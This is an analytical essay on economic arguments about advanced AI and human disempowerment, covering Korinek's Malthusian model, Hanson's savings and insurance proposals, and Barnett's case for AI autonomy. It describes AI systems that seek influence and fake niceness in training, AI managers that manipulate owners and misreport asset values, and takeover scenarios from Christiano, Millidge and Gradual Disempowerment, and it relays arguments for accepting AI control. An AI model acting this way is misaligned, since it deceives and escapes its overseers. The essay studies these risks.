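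Hanson himself makes an exception for goods in fixed supply, such as seafront, where a buyer's share depends on how rich they are compared with the other buyers. If everyone spent the same fraction of their income on sea views, people with 1 per cent of all income would get 1 per cent of the views, even if they had ten times as many manufactured goods as today.

Hanson also points out that buyers with different tastes compete less for the same goods. If the rich prefer mountains, the seafront stays affordable, so on this point people should hope that AI systems' values differ from theirs. AI systems probably have no use for a sea view, but they do need land, electricity and metal. The main dispute is whether food and energy would also stay affordable or whether, as others think, people could be priced out of them.

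### The moral case for accepting a smaller role

Barnett (2025) sees the lawful route as more than the least bad option. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he distinguishes violent loss of human power from peaceful loss, in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks without war or theft. He would not call the loss peaceful if AI systems stole people's wealth or heated the atmosphere beyond what people can bear.

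Barnett compares people in the peaceful case to Europe's landed aristocrats, who dominated society until the Industrial Revolution and lost that position over one or two centuries. Many of them invested in industry and grew richer, and even those who did not could often keep their standard of living, because most of the new wealth was not taken from them. Few people now regret the change, which also benefited everyone who was not an aristocrat. Barnett thinks an impartial observer should see AI systems the same way if the systems' minds are sophisticated enough to have preferences that matter.

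Barnett imagines genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents. If one of them developed a wish of their own, even a harmless one such as collecting paperclips, the parents could rewrite that person's mind. Most people would find this horrifying. Barnett sees little difference between this arrangement and the usual plan for AI, apart from what the minds are made of. He accepts that people know much less about how AI systems will behave than about how children grow up, so he would grant AI systems freedoms gradually.

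The comparison depends on AI systems having preferences that matter morally, which nobody has established. Barnett finds this plausible, partly because many animals seem to be conscious. Readers who doubt it can still accept the economic argument, but they would count only the gains to people.

Aristocrats are also an imperfect parallel, because they came through industrialisation by owning land they could sell or invest. A person who lives on wages and owns nothing is closer to one of their farm labourers, whose descendants did well because factories needed workers. Full automation would remove that need. A commenter on Barnett's essay added that the aristocrats lost ground to people who earned good wages, whereas AI systems that anyone can copy would probably earn no more than their upkeep. Barnett replied that freed slaves also started with nothing and had to work for wages, and that AI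 systems might earn more than subsistence before their numbers caught up with demand. If the commenter is right, AI systems would never save much, and the transfer of wealth from people to machines that this view defends would be small.

In comments from 2026, Barnett went further and compared people today with hunter-gatherers facing the spread of farming. Farming ended their way of life, but he thinks it was good overall. He says he is "happy to take that trade" with AI, although he thinks there is a small but real risk of human extinction. He also expects people to eventually lose control of the future anyway, so he thinks preventing an AI takeover now would only postpone that loss.

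Hanson also rejects the idea that being outgrown is a reason to stop. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he imagines someone who wants to ban space travel because space is so much bigger than Earth that its inhabitants would one day outnumber Earth's and might even kill them. Hanson considers this a mistake, since no space people exist yet and any who come to exist would be our descendants. The comparison will persuade only readers who already think of AI systems as a kind of descendant.

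### People without savings

According to the US Census Bureau, over 40 per cent of Americans aged 56 to 64 had no private retirement savings in 2020, and the proportion was higher among younger people. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* (2023), Hanson concedes that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and that without charity or insurance they might starve. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that if everyone saves at a similar rate, AI systems and their owners will grow richer relative to everyone else, a group that includes almost everyone alive today.

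Hanson proposes that workers insure themselves in advance. A fund would hold shares, bonds and property from around the world and split each unit into two tickets. One would pay out if most jobs suddenly vanished before a set date, for example if the proportion of people in the labour force fell from over 35 per cent to under 10 per cent in less than ten years. The other would pay out if that did not happen. Only one ticket in each pair would pay out, and the unit would cover it, so the issuer would take no risk. Workers would buy the job-loss tickets, and investors who thought such losses unlikely would buy the others. He puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk at about $300 a year.

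That price is too low to insure workers against losing their wages for good. At a 1 per cent risk, a fair premium of $300 buys a payout of $30,000, which replaces one year's wages. A worker who never expects to earn again would need about $600,000 to draw $30,000 a year at a 5 per cent return, and a fair premium for that is $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. The trigger is also poorly suited to a gradual decline. If the proportion of people in the labour force took twelve years to fall from 35 to 10 per cent, the tickets would pay nothing.

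Hanson admits that he has never persuaded anyone to pursue the plan, and that regulations may forbid selling such tickets to workers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson answered that there would be less damage if more people had insurance.

Barnett relies more on transfers. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the income that replaces wages includes dividends, government welfare and charity. Economists who study the question also think people would need such income. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* concludes that if wages fall far enough, only widespread ownership of capital or public benefits could prevent mass misery. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, work out when all national income would go to the owners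 of capital, and favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy.

Such transfers would be affordable. World output is now about $15,000 per person. Paying everyone that amount would take a tenth of output in an economy ten times as large, and 0.1 per cent in one a thousand times as large. But the reply lacks a reason to think that governments would pay it, especially to people in other countries. The machines' owners may live in a few rich countries, while many of the people who lose their wages live elsewhere. Hanson himself warns that plans to tax some local people to support others can fail badly, because the whole region may lose its income at once.

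### Whether relative power matters in itself

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that people might be comfortable but argues that the outcome would still be bad. It argues that once machines do the work, states and companies lose their incentive to care about people, and people find it much harder to rise above where they started. The inequalities that existed when the change came could become permanent.

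This also weakens the answer to the problem of savings, because people with no savings would depend on benefits, and benefits depend on political influence. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes a pessimistic "thin veneer" view, on which governments and owners look after workers only because they need them. On that view, even workers who kept their jobs would lose influence if those jobs became a small part of the economy. So a fall in people's relative position could also lower their living standards.

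In the discussion with Turner, Barnett replied that everyone already lives with this kind of weakness. The rest of the world could easily kill any one person or take what they own, yet most people do not live in fear, because the law protects them. But the rest of the world is made up of other people, each of whom is just as weak alone and wants the same protection. People in a world of far richer AI systems would be more like a minority that shares a country with a powerful majority, and majorities have often treated minorities badly. Although Barnett's reply shows that weakness need not be dangerous, it does not show that people as a group would be safe.

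Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines a world of ems, which are computer copies of human brains, working at enormous speed while ordinary people live off their investments. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called it silly to worry that these people would be marginal, since nobody pities the main shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars. But he also pointed out that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year, so if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had called a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

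## The view that people can be priced out of land, energy and materials

Hanson's retirees can live well on their savings only if food, housing and energy stay affordable. The economist Anton Korinek has built a model in which these things can become too expensive for people, even though every machine pays for what it uses and nobody breaks a law. He calls this the return of Malthus, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until people have barely enough to live on.

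*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) divides economic history by which input is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, so population growth mostly left less for each person. Afterwards, workers were scarce, and output in rich countries grew about twentyfold. If machines could do everything workers do, land, energy and raw materials would again be scarce instead of workers, and people would have to share them with machines.

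### People and machines in one model

The January 2018 version of the model expresses in equations Korinek's parallel between people and machines, both of which supply labour and absorb output. A group of either kind grows if it gets more than its subsistence, shrinks if it gets less, and stays the same size if it gets exactly that amount.

Total output, Y, follows this formula:

Y = T^a × (Ah Lh + Am Lm)^(1 − a)

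Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines. Ah and Am are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do. The sum in brackets is total work, so a machine that does four times as much as a person counts as four people. T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that T's owners receive as rent. People and machines earn the rest as wages, in proportion to the work they do.

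Because T cannot grow, each extra worker adds less than the one before. If a is one half and total work quadruples, output only doubles, so the pay for each unit of work halves. Machines keep multiplying, and pay keeps falling, until a machine earns only its upkeep. At that point:

human wage = a machine's upkeep × (Ah / Am)

If a machine costs $20 a day to keep running and does the work of four people, a person earns $5 a day, provided that wages are the only income that pays for the machines' upkeep. If machines also own some of the land, energy and materials, rent pays for part of their upkeep, so their numbers grow further and the human wage falls below $5.

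Korinek then draws a curve, which he calls the Malthusian frontier, through all the combinations of people and machines that the economy can support permanently without waste. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different division of T between them. At one end, people own all of T and machines consume only their upkeep, whether the machines are property or are free but own nothing. At the other end, machines own all of T.

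The shape of the curve depends on how much work machines do relative to their upkeep. If they do little, every machine takes resources that could have supported a person. Machines start to benefit people once (1 − a) × Am, divided by a machine's upkeep, exceeds Ah divided by a person's subsistence. Above that threshold, the first machines produce more than they use, and the surplus can support more people than could live without machines.

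### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than Korinek's, a is one half and T is 1. A person does 1 unit of work, a machine does 4, and each needs 0.1 units of output to subsist. With these numbers, a machine is worth having if it does more than twice as much work as a person.

| Who owns the fixed factor | People | Machines | Output | Human wage | Rent per person |
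| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, in a world without machines | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| People own all of it | 133 | 67 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| People own half of it | 93 | 218 | 31 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 400 | 40 | 0.0125 | 0 |

Without machines, 100 people do 100 units of work and produce 10 units of output, the square root of 100. Each person gets 0.1, half from wages and half from rent.

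When people own all of T and machines arrive, machines multiply until each earns 0.1, which happens when total work reaches 400. Output is then 20, enough to support 200 workers, and 133 people and 67 machines together do the 400 units of work. A person's wage is only a quarter of subsistence, but rent covers the rest. The economy supports a third more people than it did before the machines arrived.

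If machines own half of T, they receive half the rent and use it to multiply. The economy then supports about 93 people and 218 machines, compared with 100 people in a world without machines. If people own five-ninths of T, the economy still supports 100 of them.

If machines own everything, 400 of them use up all the output. A person could find work, but only at a wage of 0.0125, an eighth of subsistence, so no people are left. Output is four times as high as in the world without machines.

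### The long-run result and its exceptions

The example stops at machines that do four times as much work as a person. Korinek also has a general result, with many different goods, for machines whose productivity keeps rising. He gives it the punning name "Law of Iron Population". In the long run, both the human wage and the number of people fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

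- AI systems own nothing beyond their upkeep, so people receive all the rent.
- AI systems have no use for the fixed factors that go into people's goods.
- Human labour is essential for making something that AI systems cannot do without.

In the one-good example, the first condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose machines become ten times as productive, so that each does the work of 40 people. If people own all of T, the economy supports about 1,030 of them. If they own half, it supports about 765, up from 93. In both cases the wage falls almost to zero, but rent rises by far more than wages fall. Whatever numbers are chosen, people with a secure share of the land could always work it themselves without the machines, so their population could fall towards zero only if their share of T did too.

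People could lawfully lose their share of land, energy and materials if AI systems were more patient than people, one of the advantages that Korinek considered in September 2018. Suppose a family owns land that brings in $10,000 a year, and a buyer run by an AI system offers $300,000 for it. If the family has debts or medical bills, it might accept, and its children would then have no income from the land. The AI system could wait decades for an owner to accept, and might never need to sell.

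The second condition seems unlikely to hold on Earth. People have little use for raw silicon, but people and machines both need energy, and a field that grows wheat could hold solar panels instead. Machines could leave farmland alone if they found better sites, such as deserts or orbit, but a buyer that keeps expanding would eventually want the farmland too.

The third condition requires more than a lasting demand for human work. Korinek's 2024 paper lists eight reasons why such demand might last after machines can do every job. Four are temporary: slow production and adoption of machines, know-how that nobody has written down, distrust of machines, and laws that reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and company officers. The other four could last longer. People may prefer a human therapist, want to watch human athletes and dancers, need human clergy, or want people to check that AI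 systems follow human values.

Most of these reasons don't meet the condition because they concern what human customers want. A therapist whose clients insist on a human being depends on those clients' income. If the clients own land or shares, their spending can support many therapists, but if they live on wages, it shrinks as wages fall. Only laws and human oversight could oblige AI systems themselves to pay for human work, and Korinek expects societies to relax such laws over time.

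### Why comparative advantage does not protect wages

The usual objection to such pessimism is comparative advantage. The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia spends 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

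This arithmetic assumes that the people of Sylvania can eat. Yudkowsky points out that horses still had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but it wasn't always profitable to pay for their hay. Asked about the same objection in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis 2022), Korinek answered that the theory predicts gains from exchange, but not terms good enough to make a living from. In his 2024 paper he adds that people's terms of trade, meaning the amount of other goods their work buys, could get much worse over time.

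A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, puts this view more bluntly: "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". The commenter notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and that a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, though the theory does not exclude them from trade. A related post, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, adds that no economic law makes the number of jobs match the number of people who want one.

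The essay *What about the horses* responds to objections to its author's earlier argument that advanced AI would not make human labour worthless. Many readers had asked why, in that case, horses had fared so badly. Some, including Barnett, accepted the claim but thought human labour might still be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Human labour never becomes worthless in the worked example either, since its price is 0.0125 even when machines own everything.

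Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes a stronger case for human wages. It claims only that well-paid jobs could survive, and that one reason would be limits on the amount of AI that do not apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or legal caps on the land and energy that data centres may use. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and there are too few such systems to meet demand. Nobody would use one for bookkeeping, even if it kept better books than any person, so bookkeepers would keep their jobs.

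In Korinek's model, comparative advantage stops protecting wages because anyone who can earn more than a machine's upkeep by building another one will do so, until machines are no longer scarce. In a 2024 paper, Korinek doubted that a shortage of chips would last. An Nvidia system that cost about $60,000 at the time was expensive partly because few factories could make it, and he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. A legal limit on energy or land for data centres could last longer. By keeping machines scarce, such a government decision would let comparative advantage protect wages.

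Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight, in reply to people who expect very powerful AI systems to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that collected all the rest would give up only that fraction of its income by leaving Earth's share alone. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. The sum would be trivial to Arnault, but he would refuse unless he wanted to give it.

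It would also be hard to sell Arnault something for $77, such as a biscuit, when he can buy one elsewhere for much less. Likewise, people could keep their sunlight through trade only if what they made with it was worth more to the AI systems than what the AI systems could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks this would be odd, and he seems right on that narrow point, because the owner of a technology that turns sunlight into valued goods more efficiently can always outbid the owner of a less efficient one.

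But this view leaves out the payment that owners receive. If people own the land and the sunlight that falls on it, a buyer with a better use for it has to pay them, and the more valuable that use is, the more the buyer has to pay. A farmer could lease half a field to a solar company for ten times what the wheat earned and keep the other half for food, an option horses never had because they owned no pasture.

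In the worked example, people who owned half of T could support 50 people on it without trading with the machines, and 93 by trading. So comparative advantage does make landowners better off, although it cannot provide a living for someone who has only labour to sell. This reply to Yudkowsky holds only if AI systems powerful enough to collect a star's light would still respect a farmer's title to land, which he does not expect.

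The same differences would appear between countries. Korinek told Pethokoukis that poorer countries are more exposed than rich ones because they mainly have labour to trade. A poor country with copper or empty desert would have something to sell to machines, but its people would benefit only if the payments reached them.

### An economy without human customers

A small example shows why Korinek thinks an economy could do without human demand. Suppose machines run a mine, a chip factory and a power company. The mine buys chips and electricity, the factory buys metal and electricity, and the power company buys metal and chips for new power stations. Each company's sales are another company's purchases, so all three can grow without selling anything to households. In the last row of the table, 400 machines produce 40 units of output and use all of them.

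*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the physical side of such an economy. Machines would extract materials, make parts and assemble robots. They would then build factories and power plants, and produce more chips to train the AI that controls the robots. According to the paper, the start would probably be fairly gradual because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

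A machine economy would also need savings to pay for its growth. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that automation has so far relied partly on workers' savings, so it could undermine its own funding if it cuts their pay. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and artificial labour alone can pay for further automation.

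Suppose total income is 100 and further automation costs 24 a year. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, or 6. The owners of machines and AI earn 40 and save half of it, or 20. Together they save 26, which covers the cost, but the owners' savings alone would not. If automation then shifts the split to 50 and 50, the owners save 25 and no longer need the workers' savings. Even if the change lowered total income to 98, with half of it going to the owners, they would save 24.5, which is still enough. One of Edhan and Hellman's main results is that automation can become self-financing even while it reduces output. They also find that a forward-looking investor may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

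Demand could still fall during the change. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that if many workers lose their income at once, spending can fall faster than governments can restore it, which would cost more jobs. He cites research that partly blames the Great Depression on the mechanisation of farms. The loss of customers could therefore cause a severe slump, but it would not stop machines from replacing people in the long run.

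An economy without human customers would require company owners who reinvest nearly all their profits. As long as people own the companies, they will want to spend some of the profits on themselves, but AI systems that owned themselves might reinvest nearly everything.

### Large technology firms as a forerunner

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, argues that entities of this kind already exist, since governments, churches and corporations all absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves. He thinks technology companies deserve special attention because they grow fast and their algorithms are becoming stakeholders in their own right. He told the Darden School of Business that Google and Facebook were the most tangible examples, and the school reported that technology companies had spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. The five biggest hyperscalers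 spent about $380 billion in 2025. That figure also covers other buildings and equipment, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is very large.

Korinek also divided American spending in 2018 between people and machines. Consumption by people came to $13.9 trillion, or 68 per cent of GDP. Investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, came to $3.6 trillion, or 18 per cent. Government spending, which he treats as shared, made up 17 per cent. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the country imported more than it exported.) He thinks the figure for machines is much too low, because companies record most of their AI spending as ordinary running costs.

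These figures are weak evidence that machines are taking over. Investment includes houses, hospitals and lorries, which exist to serve people, and it was a similar share of the American economy long before modern AI. Algorithms affect what a company does, but its managers still decide how much to spend on server farms, and they expect to earn the money back from human customers.

Korinek's argument about prices is more useful: the same rise in income buys a machine a much larger improvement than it buys a person. Machines mostly need chips and electricity, and chips get cheaper much faster than the labour-intensive things people spend much of their income on, such as childcare. The Darden School of Business reports his estimate that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human side had almost stagnated. This gap doesn't show whether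 AI companies are pushing up what other buyers pay for land and power, which only price data can settle.

### How well the assumptions hold

In the worked example, T's owners receive half of all income, but Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources today at less than 5 per cent. For wages to halve, total work has to quadruple if a is one half, but it has to double twenty times, a million-fold increase, if a is 0.05. If total work doubled every five years, the million-fold increase would take a century, and better technology could raise wages in the meantime.

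That calculation measures wages in goods of every kind, but in Korinek's formula the amount of land a day's pay can rent halves every time total work doubles, no matter how small a is. A worker could still afford nearly as many phones and clothes as before but be unable to rent a field.

Suppose that feeding one person takes half a hectare, which rents for $150 a year. With a at 0.05, seven doublings of total work would raise the rent about a hundredfold, to $15,000, which equals today's average income per person. Wages measured in goods would fall by only about a fifth. This is close to a worst case, because people would switch to food that needs less land and farmers would grow more on each hectare. But it suggests that people could be priced out of necessities that need a lot of land long before resources took a large share of world income.

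The supply of land and energy may not stay fixed, either. Korinek notes that expensive land led people to invent skyscrapers, and that fusion power or machines that settle beyond Earth could ease the shortage. He suggests that matter might eventually be the only input in fixed supply.

New land and energy would help wage earners only for a time. If T doubled in the worked example and machines owned all of it, the economy would support 800 machines instead of 400, and the human wage would settle at the same 0.0125. Wages would stay up only if the supply of land and energy kept growing faster than machines could multiply. Whoever owned the new resources would gain whether or not wages stayed up.

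Epoch AI expects that technological progress will slow in the long run and that land and energy will become the main limits. On this view, it is highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below subsistence, though better technology could keep them up for some time first.

The weakest assumption is probably that people multiply when they have more than they need. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have grown richer. If people own the land and do not multiply, the same technology makes them rich. Suppose the population in the worked example stays at 100 and owns all of T. Each person then receives 0.125, a quarter more than without machines. If machines become ten times as productive, each receives about 1, or ten times subsistence.

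Changing this assumption does not help people who live on wages, because their pay depends on how fast machines multiply, not on how fast people do. The assumption about machines doesn't require them to want anything, because companies build another machine whenever it will earn more than it costs. Competition between companies then brings machine pay down to cost. Korinek's 2019 paper on ethics compares people in this position to oxen, which farmers stopped using for ploughing once the work was no longer worth the feed. The paper strongly supports keeping people alive anyway. Even without help, the human population could shrink without famine if people who could not afford enough space for a family had fewer children.

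### Korinek's policy options

Korinek lists three possible responses: regular subsistence incomes for people, a "human reservation" of property that only people may hold, and measures to steer technology.

A subsistence income would pay people the difference between what they earn and what they need. If machines, or the few people who own them, held all of T in the worked example, a government would have to take 56 per cent of the rent to support 100 people. If machines were ten times as productive, it would need only about 5 per cent. A tax on rent also has an advantage over most taxes, because nobody can respond by producing less land. Korinek's 2024 paper says that a small share of the extra output would be enough, but that the politics could be hard.

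A payment fixed in dollars could still fall short. Korinek expects that chips, robots and human labour may get cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. The payment would have to follow the prices of what people need, not an average that cheap computing keeps low even when rent is expensive. Better technology could also make subsistence cheaper, for example by allowing food to be grown on less land.

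Under the reservation, people would hold rights to part of the land and energy and could not sell them freely. In the example, people with half of T could always support at least 50 people, whatever happened to wages, and 93 if they traded with machines. The ban on sales protects families from losing their land through a single bad decision or a run of bad luck. It also stops owners from selling land to raise money to move, study or start a business, though they could still lease it out. Because energy gets used up, the right to it would have to cover a fixed amount every year. A government would need to set up the reservation before most of the land changed hands, since afterwards it would have to take land back from the buyers.

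Steering technology would mean encouraging AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them. In Korinek's framework, a government would first identify harms that market prices leave out, then use taxes, limits or tradable permits to reduce them. He mentions a proposal to require an assessment of a new technology's likely social effects before companies invest heavily in it, similar to the environmental assessments many building projects need.

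This would help most if it kept human labour essential to something AI systems need, or led to machines that use little of the land and energy people depend on. It would also be the hardest of the three to enforce. Korinek himself warns that markets reward whoever has the fewest scruples, and that armed forces might sponsor the race to build more capable AI.

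## The view that people lose control while still owning the assets

Korinek's reservation would keep land and energy in human hands, and Hanson's retirees would live on shares and savings they still own. Both ideas assume that owners control what they own. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of the world even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system plotted against anyone. Legal ownership would offer little protection, because the owners would depend on systems they could no longer understand or direct.

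### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need human work, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on it. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who may refuse an order they find monstrous. A song or a religion spreads only if people take it up.

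The argument then goes in steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people's work, spending and consent.
2. AI offers a cheaper or better substitute for people in each of them.
3. Managers and officials who keep people involved lose ground to rivals who do not.
4. As institutions need people less, people have less to withhold, and institutions drift towards aims such as growth or security for their own sake.
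5. Decline in one system speeds decline in the others.
6. In the end people can neither direct resources nor undo the change, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

People influence the economy as workers, customers and decision-makers. Suppose wages are 60 out of a national income of 100, and households spend most of them. Firms then have good reason to build houses and bake bread. If wages fall to 10 and firms reinvest most of their profits, the largest orders are for chips, power stations and robots. AI systems would also approve the loans, choose the suppliers and plan the factories, so fewer people would be in a position to object to a plan that harms a town. This could happen without any firm wanting it, because a firm that kept its human loan officers would pay more for slower decisions and lose customers to a firm that used AI.

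The paper's only chart shows wages collapsing. As *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* points out, the chart follows the Korinek and Suh scenario in which the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. The essay's author hoped that AI could help people take on ever more complex work, but partly conceded after Trammell pointed out that high wages are a reason to automate a job. So the chart illustrates what full automation would do, but isn't evidence that it will happen.

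The economic decline would spread because companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government that might have protected human jobs would then face richer opponents and a less sympathetic public. If it relied on taxes from AI companies, it would also have less reason to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

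One critic asked why the links between the three systems would not work in people's favor, since people start out with money, votes and cultural influence and could use each to defend the others. This is a good objection, because feedback can speed up a change but can't start one. In this argument, the change starts mostly because of competition between firms and between states, so a lot depends on how much a firm or state loses by keeping people in charge.

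### Owners who cannot check their managers

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues against the idea that humanity could live as investors and stay in charge through its capital. Shareholders have little say even in today's companies and can usually stop only the worst abuses. Managers know the business and think about it all day, while a typical investor owns a tiny share of each of hundreds of firms and has no reason to study any one of them.

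Millidge expects AI managers to make this much worse. They would think faster than their owners, coordinate more easily with each other and work in new industries that investors understand poorly. He therefore thinks people could pass the point of no return while they still owned most of the economy.

An owner who distrusts an AI manager could use another AI system to audit it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes systems relying more and more on AI to monitor itself as people become less able to verify the work. That could still work if the auditors were honest and made different mistakes from the managers, but an owner who could check neither condition would have to take both on trust.

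This part of the argument depends least on analogy, because the gap between owners and managers already exists and economists have studied it for decades. But owners can discipline a company without understanding it. They can sell the shares of a firm that does badly, and a buyer can replace its managers. This protection would last as long as reported profits and share prices accurately reflected how the firm was doing.

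Millidge also argues that the returns would shift away from the original owners. In a fast-changing economy, much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders often cannot invest in. Owners also cannot charge for value they do not foresee. If a landowner rents out a site for $3,000 a year, the going rate, and the tenant's new kind of factory earns $10,000 a year there after all costs except rent, the tenant keeps $7,000. If AI systems ran such factories and could keep the money, they would build up capital of their own.

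Millidge says a leak of 1 per cent is enough to shrink the owners' share geometrically. How much this matters depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all wealth doubles every few years, people reinvest everything they earn, and AI systems keep a fixed fraction of the returns on capital that people own and all of the returns on their own capital.

| Fraction of returns on human capital that AI systems keep | People's share of wealth after ten doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
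| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

With a leak of 1 per cent, people would still own more than half of everything after 130 doublings, which is far more growth than the solar system could supply. With a leak of half, they would lose their majority within three doublings, or about 13 years at 18 per cent growth. Millidge guesses that incumbents today capture less than half of new value, but the rest goes to other people, such as founders and managers. AI systems would receive it only if they could keep money, in law or in practice.

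Like Barnett, Millidge compares people to the landed aristocracy, but he draws the lesson that the aristocrats lost control even though they started with most of the capital and political power. The two accounts are compatible, since Millidge also thinks people would probably live better during the transition than they do now, though they would lose the ability to decide what happens next. He expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries.

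He would prevent this by not letting AI populations copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. He sees little direct profit in building such systems and expects them to come instead from mistakes, hostile people, or firms that give their systems slightly more freedom each year.

### Christiano's two ways of losing control

An accurate share price would protect owners, but Paul Christiano's March 2019 post *What failure looks like* gives a reason to doubt that the numbers would stay accurate. Its first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it needs a score. A system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it cannot learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because no quick test exists.

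People would therefore give AI systems goals that stand in for what they care about, such as profit in place of usefulness to customers, or fewer complaints in place of safer streets. These substitutes would work well at first. Once honest improvements ran out, the easiest way to meet the goals might be to manipulate customers and regulators or suppress complaints.

In one of Christiano's examples, investors "own" shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. For a simpler case, suppose a pension fund tells an AI manager to raise the reported value of its holdings. After some years of good investments, the manager finds it easier to buy assets that are hard to price and to value them generously. The members' statements improve every quarter, and on paper nobody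 has taken anything from them.

People would notice some of these problems and fix them, but as the systems grew more complex, the repairs would also need AI, which would pursue some measurable goal of its own. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

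The other part of the post concerns AI systems that want influence. Developers keep the systems that do well in training. A system that wanted power for its own sake would also do well, because good performance would get it more work and trust. So its score would look the same as an honest system's.

Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. He noted that many different goals would make a system seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its designers intended. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, and an early system might be too clumsy to gain anything by pretending, so it would settle into doing what people want. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

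At first, AI systems would earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. Rewarding the systems that seemed nicest would teach them to seem nice. Eventually society would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once, and from then on these systems would gain less by behaving well. A war or a large cyberattack might set off a chain of failures that left them in control. People could also lose control without a disaster, if military leaders gave an order one day and nothing happened.

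A reader warned in the comments that such wording had misled people, including a journalist at Vox, into picturing a future without robot armies. By that stage the machines would hold nearly all the military force, so people could not take back control even if they united. This part of Christiano's account is therefore closer to a sudden takeover made possible by years of ordinary commerce. It depends on training producing systems that seek influence, while the part about measurable goals requires only a problem already familiar from human institutions, such as schools that teach to the test.

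Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it would be too late to change course once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, the AI workers could stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the change.

People can depend heavily on AI without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost real influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People delegate decisions all the time and stay in control because they can still change the goals, the rules and who has authority. By this test, owners who can dismiss their company's AI manager and run the business without it have not lost control, even if they rarely intervene.

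### The comparison with oil states

The governments of countries that live on oil do not need their citizens' work. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in democracy, development and civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises how Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this hypothesis to AI, which they call "the intelligence curse". All industries could come to resemble oil fields, because anyone with capital could rent AI workers and produce wealth without human labour.

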